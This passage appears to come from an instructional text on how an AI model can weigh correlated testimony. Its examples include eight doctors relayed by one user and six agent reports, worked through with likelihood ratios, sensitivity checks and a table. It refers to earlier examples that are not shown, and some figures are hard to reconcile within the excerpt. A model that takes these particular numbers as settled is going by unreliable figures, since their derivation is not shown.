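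The discount for dependence then varies with the correlation, which the assistant will usually have to guess. It could use the effective-number formula instead of the exact calculation. That would count the five doctors as 1.7 independent doctors and the three as 1.5, for a likelihood ratio of 14.6 and an estimate of 83%. If the assistant doesn't know how the doctors within each group are connected, it can count each root once, which gives a ratio of 5.4 and an estimate of 64%.

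The last step applies the reporter-reliability formula from the case of the nine experts. Besides the ratio of 10.2, the formula requires the probability that all eight doctors would really agree. On these assumptions, that probability is 21% if the treatment doesn't help and 2% if it does.

The assistant should apply the reporter's limit last because one user relayed all eight opinions. If it discounted each opinion separately for the user's unreliability and then multiplied the results, it would be treating one user as eight independent messengers, and it would get a ratio of about 400 and an estimate of over 99%. If eight users had each reported one doctor's view, it would make sense to discount each report separately and then allow for the shared guideline and audit.

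#### Which guess matters most

Because so many of the numbers are assumed, an assistant should check how much each one affects the result. In the cardiologist example, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the estimate only from 53% to 55%. If all eight doctors relied on the same guideline, the estimate would be 44%. If only 1% of users falsely reported unanimity, instead of 5%, it would be 70%. The most useful follow-up is therefore to ask for details that help establish whether the user really heard this from eight doctors, such as what each of them objected to.

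The balance is different when an assistant can read the reports itself. The table shows how likely the claim is when the assistant reads the six agreeing reports from earlier and when a user says that all six agree. As before, it assumes that the user reports real unanimity 90% of the time.

| Correlation within a source | Reports read directly | User's word, 1 in 1,000 false (assumed) | User's word, 1 in 20 false (assumed) |
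|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 96% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 89% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 83% | 74% |
| 1 | 78% | 77% | 73% |

An assistant that reads six agents' outputs in a log needs to know how the agents are connected, because this can change its estimate by 20 percentage points. If it has only a report from a user who may well be mistaken, the connections hardly matter. In the last column, independent reports are slightly weaker evidence than copies, for the same reason that a user's report of nine unanimous experts was weaker than a report of three.

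When the assistant can't find out how the reports are connected, it can give the user two estimates instead of one. The claim is about 98% likely if the six agents worked separately and 78% likely if each group of three copied one result. The assistant can also say what evidence would show which estimate applies, such as a log of the files each agent opened.
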